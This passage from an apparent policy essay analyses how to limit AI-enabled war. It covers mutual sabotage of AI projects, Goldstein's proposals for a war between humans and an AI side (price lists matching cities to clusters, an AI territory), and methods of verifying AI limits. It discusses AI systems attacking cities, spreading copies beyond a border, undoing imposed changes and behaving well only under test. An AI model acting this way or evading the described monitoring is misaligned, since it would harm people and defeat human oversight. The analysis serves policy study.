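In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether all this is needed, since China and the United States are probably only months apart and neither may gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one.

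In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. Rivals have less reason to attack AI if an attack would achieve less. But under MAIM, protecting a large AI project looks like preparation for a bid for dominance, so the two strategies give opposite advice about whether to shield data centres.

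### Remedies for a human–AI war

MAIM is meant to restrain human governments before any of them builds an AI too powerful to control. Goldstein considers what might limit a war in which one side was already an AI. The paper only sketches its remedies, which would make the two sides more alike.

One proposal is to keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate. Each side could then spare the other's civilians, and attacking a civilian AI or using one to fight would be a breach. But a general-purpose model can do both jobs. A copy that schedules hospital appointments could plan air raids an hour later, with the same weights but different instructions. Separate models on separate hardware would make the distinction firmer. Even then, the rule would work only if the AI side cared what happened to its civilians, and nobody knows whether it would.

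Szilard's price lists, from a 1955 article, would set out what an attacker would lose for each kind of attack. In Goldstein's version, the list might match each human city with a particular computer cluster. If the AI side destroyed a city, humans would destroy the matching cluster and then stop. Destroying more than that cluster would be a breach.

Setting how much a side could destroy in return for an attack would be difficult. Each side would have reason to exaggerate the value of what it might lose, so that the other could destroy less. The values would also go out of date. If an AI side had 20 equal clusters, losing one would cut its computing capacity by 5%, but after it built 20 more, losing one would cut it by only 2.5%. The strongest objection is that a set penalty can look like permission. An AI side that thought destroying a city was worth losing a cluster might attack and accept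 the loss, whereas a ban on attacking cities offers no such exchange.

Goldstein's most unusual suggestion is to give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica. A war could then focus on the territory's borders. A coastline is about as clear a threshold as exists, and sending forces across it would be a breach. Antarctica is an awkward choice because a treaty already bans military bases there. Lamberth and Scharre count that ban among the successful limits that states set in advance.

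Goldstein's own account of why bargains fail raises a more basic problem. Handing over territory that makes its owner stronger changes the balance of power, and the new owner may later demand more. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that would have given a decisive advantage to whichever side held it. A territory with its own power stations and chip factories would similarly free the AI side from its dependence on people, which is one of the main things humans have to bargain with. The border would also not contain the AI if copies were running elsewhere.

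Goldstein adds that the two sides might agree on weapons limits more easily if AI systems had physical or partly biological bodies. Germs and gas could then threaten both sides, at least if the biological parts were vulnerable to them. But giving AI systems such bodies would make them easier to hurt, and they might later try to undo the change.

### Checking limits on software

Most of these proposals need some form of verification. Lamberth and Scharre describe four ways to check a limit on AI: inspecting the software, looking at a weapon's external features, watching how it behaves, and controlling computer hardware.

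Inspections worked for some nuclear treaties because inspectors could measure something physical. For example, one treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* says there is no equivalent for AI, because researchers cannot yet examine a model's inner workings and reach a verdict that experts generally accept. A model may also behave well in a test but differently afterwards.

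Lamberth and Scharre suggest stopping a government from changing its software after an inspection by monitoring the software continuously or building the permitted program into hardware that cannot be rewritten. With monitoring, however, a routine update on the eve of a war could set off an alarm and look like preparation for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a data centre's code and report only whether it complied, which would protect secrets, but both governments would have to trust the AI inspector. If this worked, governments could use it to check the limits on automated research and the separation of civilian from military AIs. It is much less likely to work for launch decisions, because a nuclear power would be extremely reluctant to open its command system to a rival.

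External features are easier to check than software. If governments fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. Several Cold War treaties also banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones had nuclear warheads. Governments could use the same method to check compliance with a limit on swarm size or the border of an AI territory. But they could not use it to check whether a person approved an attack, and a ban on all small armed drones would also deprive armies of drones that people steer.

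States can also watch behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous ships should act near other vessels, including giving clear signals before using force. An observer on another ship could see a breach without knowing anything about the program. States can use the same kind of evidence for limits on attacking hospitals, data centres or power stations, although it may take months to establish who carried out a cyberattack.

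Tracking chips is the best way to check compliance with limits on computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues would require a licence for each sale of advanced chips and a report each time they moved. Tamper-evident cameras would confirm that chips were still in a declared data centre, satellites would look for undeclared ones, and officials would confirm the disposal of old chips. A chip could also measure how long signals take to reach it from several known places, which would locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually close enough to identify the country.

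None of this shows what a chip is computing. Lamberth and Scharre think controls work best on training, which needs many chips in one place, and much less well once a trained model can run on fewer chips. MIRI would therefore apply limits earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or to the concentration of chips in data centres. These are easier to see, but limiting them would also delay useful AI.

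War removes many of these checks. Inspectors leave, governments cut camera feeds, and each side moves its equipment to protect it. An army is left mainly with what it can observe itself or learn from spies: the weapons that arrive, what they hit, and large buildings that satellites can photograph.

### Comparing the proposals

Five properties help a limit last between enemies: both sides can recognise it, they can detect breaches from outside, it binds them both, each can respond to a breach with the same kind of breach, and keeping it remains worthwhile during a war. The table assumes a war between states, except in the last three rows, which concern a war between humans and AI.

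| Proposed limit | Easy to recognise? | Visible from outside? | Binding on both sides? | Open to an answer in kind? | Worth keeping in wartime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks on nuclear command | Mostly; some equipment has other uses | Partly; the victim may find an intruder but not know the aim | Yes, between nuclear powers | Yes, but at great risk | Usually; a side hoping to disarm its enemy would break it |
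| No attacks on data centres | Partly; servers also sit in ordinary offices | Yes for bombs, less so for intrusions | Yes, if both have them | Yes | Doubtful; it protects the enemy's military software |
| No attacks on energy, finance or healthcare | Yes for hospitals, less so for shared grids | Yes for the damage, less so for the culprit | Yes | Yes | Likely for hospitals, doubtful for power |
| No AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Yes, for the final decision | No | Yes, between nuclear powers | Yes, but copying the breach adds to the danger | Yes, unless leaders fear a strike that kills them first |
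| A person approves every attack | Only with a shared definition | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful; jamming favours drones that decide alone |
| No attacks above a set scale, or that spread | Spread is clearer than scale | Yes, but only after the harm | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the harm could return to the attacker |
| A ceiling on computing power | Yes, it is a number | Partly; large sites are visible, their work is not | Yes, but it restricts the leader more | Yes, by training larger models | Doubtful; a larger model might win the war |
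| No fully automated AI research | No, automation is gradual | No | Yes | Yes, by copying it; MAIM relies on sabotage | Doubtful; the possible prize is too large |
| Separate civilian and military AIs | Only on separate hardware | No | Only if the AI side values its civilians | Perhaps | Unknown |
| A price list for losses | Yes, once published | Yes, for destroyed cities and clusters | Only if both accept the prices | Yes, that is its purpose | Only while the prices seem fair |
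| A territory for AI systems | Yes, especially a coastline | Yes for invasions, not for hidden copies | Yes, if the AI side values the land | Yes | Unknown |

The limit on launch decisions could last even though nobody can see a breach, because most governments would gain little by breaking it. A government would gain more if it expected an attack on its command system to leave it unable to retaliate. The teams that planned to automate their launch decisions in Schneider and her colleagues' wargame were in this position. Two nuclear powers that want people to keep making these decisions therefore have a strong reason to leave each other's command systems alone.

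A missile strike on a data centre is easy to see, but a rule against such attacks protects too much, because data centres can also host military work. Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of sparing consumer services would narrow the rule, provided that those services ran in separate buildings with no military work inside. Cloud companies would have to give up some of their freedom to run any customer's work wherever there is spare capacity, and let someone check what runs in those buildings.

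A separate territory for AIs and a list of set penalties for attacks are the clearest limits for a human–AI war, but both would have to exist before the war began. Humans would need to hand over land, or help build computing clusters valuable enough to threaten, while they were still strong enough to refuse.
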